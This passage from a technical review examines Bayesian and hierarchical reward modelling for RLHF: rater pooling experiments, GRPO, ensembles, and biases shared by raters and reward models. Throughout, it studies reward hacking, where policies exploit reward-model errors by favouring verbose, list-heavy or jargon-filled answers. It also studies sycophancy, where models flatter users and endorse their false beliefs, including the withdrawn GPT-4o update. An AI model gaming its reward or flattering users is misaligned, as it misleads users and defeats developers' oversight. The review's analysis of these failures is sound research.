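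*RewardUQ* leaves out policy optimisation to study the uncertainty estimates on their own, so its results can't show which method best prevents over-optimisation. An uncertainty estimate can be well calibrated on ordinary pairs of responses and still be too low for the responses a policy finds during optimisation.

The effect of shrinkage also depends on the optimisation algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers now use instead of PPO, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a Bayesian fit halves all the rewards for one prompt, it also halves their standard deviation, so the policy receives the same update. GRPO therefore removes the benefit of shrinking more on poorly understood prompts, described in the section on shrinkage, and only shrinkage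 that differs between responses to the same prompt can help.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how GRPO can amplify an error. Four responses to a request for a brief tip have an average reward of 9. A good, concise answer scores 8 and a verbose one scores 20. GRPO standardises these rewards to −0.15 for the good answer and +1.66 for the verbose one, so training discourages the good answer. The paper proposes predicting a range of plausible rewards for each response and giving less weight to responses with wide ranges. Like the pooling weight, this method divides the observed variance into signal and noise.

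They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three datasets. But their guarantee that the ranges contain the true reward assumes that new responses resemble those used for calibration, which came from the same source as the training data. Optimisation gradually makes that assumption false. The ranges also come from the spread of rewards in the training data, so they can be narrow even for a response unlike any that people have rated.

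### What synthetic labels leave out

A gold model always labels the same pair the same way. Reversing 25% of its labels at random adds inconsistency. Two raters who each made random mistakes on 25% of pairs would agree on 62.5% of them, which is within the 60% to 75% range that Coste and colleagues cite for people. But human disagreement is concentrated on close pairs, as the section on raters described, while random reversals are just as common on pairs where one response is far better.

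If each pair of responses had its own reward gap, and 75% of labels favoured the better response on every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit would give every pair a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. A slightly better response would then look the same as a vastly better one. With clean labels, the best-fitting gap would be infinite in both cases. Neither kind of label follows the Bradley-Terry assumption that larger gaps produce more consistent choices. Drawing each label at random, with the probability implied by the gold scores, would be more realistic.

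Random reversals could overstate the benefit of the methods tested here. They sometimes mark a terrible response as the winner, which people seldom do, and such mistakes make the members of an ensemble disagree more. Random reversals also don't depend on the responses, whereas human raters can share a bias. If most raters prefer longer answers, every proxy learns that preference, and neither averaging nor a variance penalty would detect it. A gold model trained on human choices may share the preference too, which would make it part of the experiment's true reward.

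The gold labels also all come from a single rater. With no differences in slope or taste between raters to estimate, these experiments can't test partial pooling.

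## Experiments that pool across raters or prompts

Raj tested partial pooling across raters on the PRISM dataset, which records who gave each label. His method, PEBS, adjusts a shared reward model's scores to each rater and pulls the adjustments towards the population average. His study is the closest existing test of a hierarchical treatment of raters. Most of the experiments measure how well the adjusted scores predict a rater's own ratings, but he also trained policies in two experiments.

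### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 21,474 PRISM preference pairs, without telling it who had made each choice. The resulting reward model picked the preferred response in 64% of 5,402 pairs from raters it had not seen. He then fitted a straight line for each rater j:

rating = a_j · reward + b_j + error.

Ratings run from 0 to 100. For rater j, the slope a_j is how many rating points one extra point of reward adds, and the offset b_j is the baseline. He shrank the slopes and offsets separately, using the pooling weight described earlier, and left the reward model unchanged.

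For 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each, he held back some ratings and predicted them from the rest:

| Prediction | Typical error (points) | Change from one common line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines, shrunk | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each rater, and shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points. His variance estimates explain why shrinkage adds so little. Ratings scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, and offsets vary across raters with a variance of 116, so a rater's own record gets half the weight in the estimated offset after about five ratings (23.5²/116). PRISM raters gave about 46 ratings on average, which raises that weight to roughly 0.9.

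Raters with fewer ratings benefit more from shrinkage. The shrunken lines beat the common line once a rater had five ratings, while the separate lines needed 20 to match it. But with around three ratings, the shrunken lines did worse than the common one. The estimated variances were probably wrong for such small samples, because with the right variances shrinkage cannot do worse on average than ignoring the rater's data. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five ratings.

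The gain was smaller in stricter tests, at 7.55% when the model predicted later ratings from earlier ones and 5.88% when it predicted ratings from conversations left out of the fitting. On the second test, a rival method that groups raters around learned prototypes gained 8.13%. For 28% of raters, predictions with shrinkage were worse than those from the common line. This is most likely for raters with unusual standards and few ratings, because their estimates move furthest towards an average that does not describe them.

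Estimating the population's spread adds little error when there are many raters. In simulations based on PRISM, Raj found that it raised the average squared error of the slopes by about 0.2% with 1,394 raters and 4% with 100. He also tried the method on only five groups, treating each of five quality scores in HelpSteer2, such as coherence and verbosity, as a rater. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the error on coherence fell by 42% for one base model but rose by 110% and 171% for two others. In both cases where the error rose, the reward model gave nearly the same prediction for every response. Raj does not claim that this caused the increases, but a slope is hard to estimate when the reward hardly varies.

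### Most of the gain comes from offsets

A rater's offset cancels when the rater compares two responses. When Raj shrank only the offsets, the error on PRISM fell by 7.46%. Shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%, and shrinking both reduced it by about one percentage point more than shrinking the offsets alone. The offsets helped even when he randomly shuffled the reward scores, because knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their ratings without any information about the response.

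The variances are consistent with this, since the squared error fell by about 107, from 25.52² to 23.33², which is close to the offsets' variance of 116. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore comes from baselines, which have no effect on best-of-n or on the best policy for a prompt. The rest comes from the slopes, but positive slopes cannot reorder responses, and pair accuracy stayed at 68.34%.

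A better slope can still make predicted probabilities more accurate, for instance by lowering confidence for a rater who barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones. On held-out pairs, Raj found that shrinkage lowered the average Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7%, though the loss on a typical pair hardly changed. He attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. That explanation can't be right if the same rater judged both responses in each pair, because the offset then drops out of the loss and the whole gain has to come from the slopes.

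The replication on PluriHarms is also hard to interpret. Shrinking slopes and offsets together reduced the error in predicted harm ratings by 9.66%, but shrinking either alone increased it. Raj centres the reward scores for each rater, so an offset should capture how harshly that person rates on average. With 150 ratings per person, the offset should help even without a separate slope.

He also derived a formula that forecasts the gain from a small pilot sample. For each rater, it multiplies the variance that offsets and slopes add to ratings by the share that the rater's data can recover. For four datasets of numerical ratings, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gains. For MultiPref, where people say which of two responses they prefer and how strongly, the formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%.

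Raj blames MultiPref's five-point scale, which violates the assumption of normally distributed errors. If raters' baselines cancel in comparisons, that would also explain the tiny gain, but not why the forecast was so high. MultiPref is more like the usual reward-model data than the numerical ratings are, so its result better indicates what PEBS would add with such data.

### Reinforcement learning with calibrated rewards

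Better predictions of ratings do not by themselves show that an optimised policy improves. Raj reports, in a single sentence, one reinforcement learning test that used PPO on PRISM to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. The uncorrected reward collapsed at KL values of 1.0 and above, while the run with shrunken calibration did not collapse. The gap in reward, as scored by a judge, was 2.16, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Raj preregistered the test, which makes it less likely that he picked a favourable result from many.

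Taken at face value, this is the most direct evidence that pooling across raters curbs over-optimisation. But the paper does not report the number of training runs, the judge's scale or the KL penalty. It also does not explain how 1,394 lines were turned into a reward for one policy, which could be done in two obvious ways.

Raj could have used the average slope and offset for every prompt. That would only stretch and shift the reward by the same amount for every rater. He could also have scored each response with the slope and offset of the rater who wrote the prompt. The offset would then be the same for every response to that prompt, so it would not change the best policy. The slope would in effect set a separate KL coefficient for each rater, so a rater with twice the average slope would get half the average penalty.

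Neither version lowers the score of an exploitative response relative to others for the same prompt. Using individual slopes would move the policy less on prompts from raters with low slopes, but a low slope mainly shows that someone's ratings respond weakly to the reward. Individual slopes would help if the reward model also tended to be wrong on those raters' prompts, but nobody has checked whether it does.

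A change in reward scale alone could make the runs differ. Suppose the raw rewards for each prompt are normally distributed with variance 1 and the KL coefficient β is 0.5. The formula in the section on shrinkage then gives the optimal policy a KL divergence of 2, which is past the point where the uncorrected run collapsed. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β and reduces the divergence to 0.5, well before that point.

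This explanation works only if the calibrated reward was smaller than the raw one, but it may have been larger. PEBS converts rewards to a 100-point scale, on which raters' slopes have a standard deviation of about five points per unit of reward. Without rescaling, the calibrated rewards could vary much more than the raw ones. The explanation also depends on what the KL value of 1.0 means. If both policies actually reached that KL, a common change of scale should have made no difference at the optimum, because both would lie on the same curve. The scale could still matter in practice, since PPO only approximates the optimum and badly scaled rewards can make training unstable.

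The collapse also came surprisingly early, at a KL divergence of 1.0. If that value covers a whole response, it is about what best-of-6 sampling produces. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to change the score by the same amount. The collapse may therefore reflect unstable training rather than a policy gradually finding responses that the reward model overrates.

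Two further runs would help to identify the cause. Multiplying all rewards by the average slope would show the effect of scale. Using each rater's separate line without shrinkage would distinguish the benefit of shrinkage from that of calibration itself.

Differences in scale between responses can matter, but these runs would miss their effect. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar inputs mainly to excessive variation in the length of their hidden states. The final layer calculates a score from these vectors, so an unusually long one can produce an extreme reward. Correcting this variation could change the order of the responses to a prompt, which PEBS cannot do with a positive slope.

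### Relabelling and retraining

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on them with direct preference optimisation. He reports that accuracy on pairs from raters outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points for a Llama model and by 12.90 for a Mistral model. The Llama figure comes from one run, and the Mistral figure is an average of seven runs, all of which showed a gain.

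The gain is large, but shrinkage may have little to do with it. Relabelling a pair replaces the person's choice with the reward model's, and because a positive slope keeps the order of the responses, the uncorrected reward would have produced the same label. The reward model's labels may be more accurate because it was trained on many people's choices and does not reproduce one person's mistakes.

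Measuring the contribution of PEBS would require a comparison with a policy trained on labels from the uncorrected reward. If the reward model also relabelled the held-out pairs, replacing people's own choices, higher accuracy would partly mean that the policy had learned to match the reward model's labels. Either way, pair accuracy does not show whether the policy's answers get worse as training continues.

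### Using rater reliability during fitting

PEBS adjusts the scores after the reward model has combined everyone's choices. A model that accounts for rater reliability during fitting can change which response ranks higher. Suppose one careful rater prefers A to B, while two raters who nearly always guess prefer B. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts B ahead. A fit given the three raters' reliabilities puts A ahead, because the two guessing raters' choices contain little information.

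Aczel and colleagues estimate reliability and item strengths together. Their algorithm alternates between calculating the probability that each choice was a real judgement rather than a guess and refitting the strengths with those probabilities as weights. For a rater who makes real judgements 80% of the time, choosing an item with a 90% chance of winning under the current fit gets a weight of 0.88, and choosing one with a 10% chance gets 0.44. For a rater who makes real judgements 30% of the time, the weights are 0.44 and 0.08, so an implausible choice by an unreliable rater has almost no influence.

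They tested the method by resampling raters thousands of times and checking how often each fit identified the best item. In a study of 28 image compression systems, they compared it with a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that also had a prior on item strengths but treated all raters alike. With raters who had passed vision and display checks, the model that included rater reliability found the best system in 99.9% of resamples, and the model without it did so in 98.9%. With unscreened raters, the rates were 61.4% and 23.6%. Three of their other datasets were so easy that both methods always found the top item.

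Agreement with the official ranking of all 28 systems hardly changed, even with unscreened raters. It was 0.843 with reliability and 0.837 without, where 1 is a perfect match. Best-of-n sampling depends on the top of the ranking, so an improvement there could matter even if overall accuracy barely changes. But the experiment has far more data per item than a reward model gets, and nobody searched for new items that would score highly.

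The two methods performed about equally when there were few raters or few comparisons per rater, because reliability was then hard to estimate. Aczel and colleagues disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, which provides this kind of evaluation and funded the compression study.

Like a model with only positive slopes, this model treats a rater with a consistent minority taste as if they were guessing. Some unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, and the model can only give their ratings no weight.

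Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, applied a similar idea to expert disagreement. Eight mental health clinicians rated five possible answers to each of 57 questions about triage and documentation, giving 657 sets of ratings in total. The researchers converted the ratings to pairwise choices and discarded ties. They then fitted a strength β for each answer and two parameters for each clinician c:

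P(c prefers A to B) = σ(γ_c + α_c · (β_A − β_B)).

Penalties pull each slope α_c towards 1 and each offset γ_c towards 0. The researchers chose their strength in advance, so the fit does not estimate how much clinicians differ. It also gives only the most probable parameter values, with no posterior uncertainty.

The offset in this formula does not cancel, but its meaning is unclear. Lamparth and colleagues intend the rater parameters to capture, among other things, whether a clinician is strict or lenient, yet a clinician who rates every answer 20 points lower makes exactly the same pairwise choices. The formula also depends on which answer comes first. If two answers are equally strong and γ_c is 1, it gives the first answer a 73% chance of beating the second, whichever answer that is.

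The researchers compared the hierarchical fit with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit by checking where each ranked the answer that the question's author considered best. The hierarchical fit always ranked that answer in the top three, while the ordinary fit ranked it last for at least one question. A single question could produce that difference. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is not ideal, and some people both wrote questions and rated answers. The researchers used the hierarchical fit to create labels for evaluating language models and did not train a policy on them.

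Another approach learns what groups of users have in common, then adapts to each person from a few labels. Chen et al., in *PAL*, report that on summaries of Reddit posts this was 1.7% more accurate than the previous best method for users in the training data and 36% more accurate for new users. We would expect sharing information across people to help new users more. However, these results only cover predicting choices between given responses.

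Such accuracy may be a poor guide to a policy's behaviour. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual measures of personalised reward models do not predict performance in deployment. Raj cites its rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31 between reward model accuracy and policy accuracy. At those correlations, if there are no ties, the more accurate of two reward models produces the more accurate policy only 54% to 66% of the time.

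### Best-of-n with a model of raters

One study, by Liu and colleagues, combines a model of raters with a test against a gold reward. They modelled rater slopes as a function of age, education and other characteristics, and fitted the model to 42,306 PRISM pairs by maximum likelihood. Raters with the same characteristics get the same slope, so the model pools them completely and does not shrink individual estimates. The reward is computed by a final layer on fixed features from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model.

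The fitted slopes differ between groups. For example, raters aged 55 to 64 had slopes 0.28 higher than those of the baseline age group, with a 95% interval from 0.277 to 0.289. Such narrow intervals are doubtful because the calculation treats all pairs as independent. About 1,500 people contributed an average of 28 pairs each, and choices by the same person tend to be related.

The researchers then generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and selected among them in several ways. One method used the estimated reward, and another used the lower end of its confidence interval, which is a form of pessimism. A third used the estimated reward minus a penalty for being far from the starting policy's usual answers. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores:

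| n | Estimated reward | Lower end of interval | Estimated reward with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 |

Pessimism improved the gold score at every n, but by less than six points, and it did not prevent over-optimisation. The gold score fell by 50 points between n = 40 and n = 128 with or without pessimism. The distance penalty scored 98 points above the plain estimate at n = 128, although its scores also declined as n grew.

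Two examples in the paper suggest why the confidence intervals helped so little. One compares two film reviews with nearly equal rewards, and the other compares two cocktail recipes with very different rewards. In both, the interval for the difference in reward is about 2.32 wide. If uncertainty is almost the same for every response, subtracting it lowers every score by about the same amount and barely changes their order. Two examples cannot show that this happens generally, but the small effect of the penalty is consistent with it.

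All the methods used the same fitted reward, so the experiment tests pessimism in a model with rater slopes, but not whether the slopes themselves reduced over-optimisation. Testing that would require a comparison with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same features and pairs.

### Pooling across prompts

There is less evidence on pooling across prompts. Raj grouped Reddit data by forum, which roughly means by topic. Each of the 18 forums had so much data that the pooling weight was close to one. The error fell by 8%, but fitting each forum separately would have reduced it by the same amount.

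Hong and colleagues' reward model uses information from other prompts more directly, by reading example comparisons before it scores a response. The examples share a criterion, such as a preference for safer answers, which the model has to infer. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as it received more examples. A change of criterion can reverse the order of two responses, which a positive slope cannot do. But every pair has the same uniform prior, so the model does not estimate how much preferences vary between prompts and shrink its estimates accordingly.

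In *EBPO*, Han, Zhou and colleagues apply empirical Bayes to prompts during reinforcement learning. They build on GRPO, which calculates a response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the responses sampled for the same prompt, and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. This average is a noisy baseline when there are few responses. If every response fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. EBPO shrinks each prompt's baseline towards a value estimated from other prompts.

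Suppose a policy gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and samples four answers per prompt. Its success rate has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05 across prompts. The sampling variance of a four-answer mean, averaged across prompts, is also 0.05, so the pooling weight is about 0.5. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, the shrunken baseline is 0.25 instead of 0. Each answer gets an advantage of −0.25, and training makes all four less likely.

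This makes learning steadier without changing what the policy is learning to maximise. Training multiplies each advantage by the gradient of log π(y|x), the direction that makes response y more likely. For any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response, its average contribution to the update is

b · Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. A better baseline reduces the random variation around the average update and leaves the average itself alone. (A baseline that includes the response's own reward also shortens the average update slightly, but does not change its direction for that prompt.)

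Shrinking the baseline therefore doesn't correct an error in the reward. In the previous section's example, a good, concise answer scored 8 and an overrated verbose one scored 20, with a group average of 9. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +11. If shrinkage lowered the baseline to 7, they would be +1 and +13. The verbose answer would still lead by 12, and over many samples the policy would move towards it.

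Han and colleagues developed the method for tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The reward in these tasks is not fitted to preference pairs, so there is no sampling error in a learned reward for shrinkage to remove.

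## Observed errors that raters and reward models share

Partial pooling pulls each rater's estimate towards the population mean, which helps only if the mean is right. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good but one is longer, and rater j treats the longer one as b_j points better. Across raters, b_j has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If each rater judges 20 such pairs, the sampling variance of a rater's own estimate is about 0.2, so partial pooling gives that estimate a weight of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.2) = 0.31. For a rater whose choices show no preference for length, pooling therefore moves the estimate from 0 to 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.34, towards the shared error.

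Collecting more labels narrows the posterior around the wrong value. A model of quality should give an average bias of zero, but the 95% interval is about 0.5 ± 0.33 with 10 raters and 0.5 ± 0.03 with 1,000. Pessimism also weakens as the posterior narrows. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the variance penalty reduces the longer answer's advantage by 0.15 with 10 raters, but by only 0.001 with 1,000. At this β, an advantage of 0.5 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the longer answer by 148.

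The problem can't be detected from the labels, since raters would make the same choices if the longer answer really were better by those amounts. A shared bias also makes raters look reliable, because it doesn't produce the conflicting labels that disagreement does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that this can happen even when raters don't influence one another, as long as they lean the same way.

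### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the preference for length in three datasets, then trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on each:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human raters | Upvotes on a forum | Generated automatically |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
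| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT labels favour longer answers only slightly. A 55.7% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23, but with the team's KL coefficient of 0.04, even that gap would multiply the optimal policy's odds of giving the longer answer over the shorter one by about 300. The reward models also seem to have exaggerated the preference. They predicted close to even odds for most training pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer.

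Some of the preference for longer answers may be legitimate, because they can contain more useful information. On WebGPT, PPO with a reward for length alone beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward. However, language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may favour longer answers too.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, in order to separate the raters' tastes from the reward models' own errors. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the same preference data scored them. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vague answers and for technical jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting. Across all five features, the correlation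 between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

The training labels partly explain the difference. Raters chose the response with list formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had it, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one used it. The reward models therefore favour lists about as much as people do, but favour jargon much more. Better labels can reduce this excess. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated response always lost cut disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

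Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with correct answers of about 170 words and with the same correct answers padded to about 480 words. The oldest model did no better than chance with the unpadded answers but usually preferred a padded correct answer to a wrong one. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. The five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

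Researchers have begun to automate the search for such errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six candidate mechanisms for reward hacking, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language, from 50 response pairs scored by one reward model. Researchers still need to test each candidate against human judgement, since people may value some of these features.

### Agreement with the user

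Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need correcting. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs, then used a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the human choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

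That regression is itself a small Bayesian Bradley-Terry model with shrinkage. The prior on each effect was centred on zero with a scale of only 0.01, but there was enough data to overcome it. The model predicted held-out choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. The preference for agreement remained despite the strong prior and good predictions, because the raters really had it.

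Whether that preference is an error depends on what the user said. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade both the agreeableness of responses and the validity of users' claims. They compared HH with Community Alignment and with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

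| Type of claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH therefore concerns claims that deserved agreement, which weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena's voters, however, rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, yet the reward model can still learn that agreement is good in general.

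A hierarchical model fitted to all three datasets could detect that they differ. It would then pull +23.4 and −2.3 towards each other, since the labels do not show which group of raters is right. One possible reason for the difference is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that such raters reward agreement more because they share the belief expressed in the prompt. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not test the conjecture.

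Shapira and colleagues also analyse a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited labels. If the model can represent the raters' choices exactly, it gives agreeing responses a higher average reward than correcting ones whenever the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction is positive. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time on the rest. The average log-odds is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so correcting responses get a slightly higher average reward.

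Optimisation amplifies the effect of any remaining reward gap. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 points higher. The optimal policy then agrees 29% of the time with β = 1 and 97% with β = 0.1. If the starting policy never agrees, the optimal policy never does either.

They measured how common such gaps are by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt containing a false belief and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. These figures describe finished reward models, so they do not show how much of the gap came from raters.

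The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions the models answered correctly without the suggestion.

Raters may also share an error because none of them knows the answer. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose, without checking facts, between a persuasive response that endorsed a misconception and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The team then selected the best of 4,096 responses from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses chosen by Claude 2's preference model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge. Optimisation still reduced sycophancy here, but much less than it could have.

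### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

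The update included several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

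The company called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the size of its contribution is unknown. It also did not describe the primary reward signal or say how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

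The checks before release also relied partly on what users liked. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI probably didn't lack feedback. If users did favour agreement, more feedback would have narrowed the posterior for their average rating, which would only have made the wrong reward look more certain.

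### Ensembles that made the same mistakes

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models would correct their individual errors. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, the highest-scoring response differed more than half the time.

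Combining five reward models worked better than using one. In best-of-n selection of Reddit post summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

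Some errors remained even in those ensembles. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers came to be lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, but lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the bias towards lists probably came from the reward models themselves.

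Adding members to an ensemble would not correct such an error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, its policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased average reward. Changing the architecture may not help either. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found a bias related to demographic identifiers in every architecture it tested, which suggests that the models learned it from the data.

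A posterior built around one network captures even less of the reward error than a varied ensemble does. Suppose every reward model scores a response 2 points too high, pretraining adds an error with variance 1, and fine-tuning adds one with variance 0.25. A Laplace approximation around one trained network holds pretraining fixed, so it might give a variance of 0.25, while an ensemble with different pretraining would give 1.25. With β = 1, the resulting penalties are about 0.13 and 0.63 points, both much smaller than the shared 2-point error. Hahami and colleagues, who derive the penalty, acknowledge that it is only as informative as the posterior used to compute it.

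A Bayesian final layer has the advantage that its variance grows as a response's features move away from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods with this property, since ensembles can be too confident far from the data. This variance would help with a summary far longer than any in the dataset, but probably less with lists. A single answer containing a list is ordinary, and a penalty computed separately for each response cannot detect that the policy uses lists too often.

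### Subtracting a known bias

A hierarchical model can include a shared bias as a separate term. For length, the model becomes

P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b_j · (length_A − length_B)), with b_j ~ N(b, s²).

After fitting the model, the developer drops the length term and optimises r alone, so the reward no longer has to include the average bias b.

This works only if the developer knows about the bias and can measure it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters. Agreement is harder to measure. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires a detector that recognises both a user's false belief and a response that endorses it. They warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

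Developers also have to separate length bias from real merit. The reward network reads the whole response, so it can represent length too. Adding 0.3 per unit of length to r and subtracting 0.3 from every b_j leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so only the priors determine how much of the length effect goes to r and how much to the b_j. A bias towards the first response shown is easier to separate from merit, because developers can randomise the order. For length, they need outside information, such as pairs of responses that differ in length but are known to be equally good.

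Fein and colleagues tested subtraction once, though without a hierarchical model. They averaged the difference in the network's final hidden state h between verbose and concise answers, scaled it to a unit vector p, and replaced h with h − (p·h)p before calculating the reward. They used each of the five reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to each of 512 new prompts. The mean absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

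The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues infer that the networks represent agreement together with useful signals.

Attempts to penalise length during reinforcement learning have also worked poorly. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, PPO did not improve the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers became shorter, but the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers only 44% of the time.

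*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can also push the policy towards another. Some methods therefore address several biases at once. *BiasReducer* (2026) identifies which attributes a reward model responds to and edits the model's final layer, which raised accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points on three benchmarks. As described earlier, Duan and colleagues weakened the link between length and reward without specifying length in advance, but accuracy on those pairs hardly improved.

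### How much over-optimisation shared errors cause

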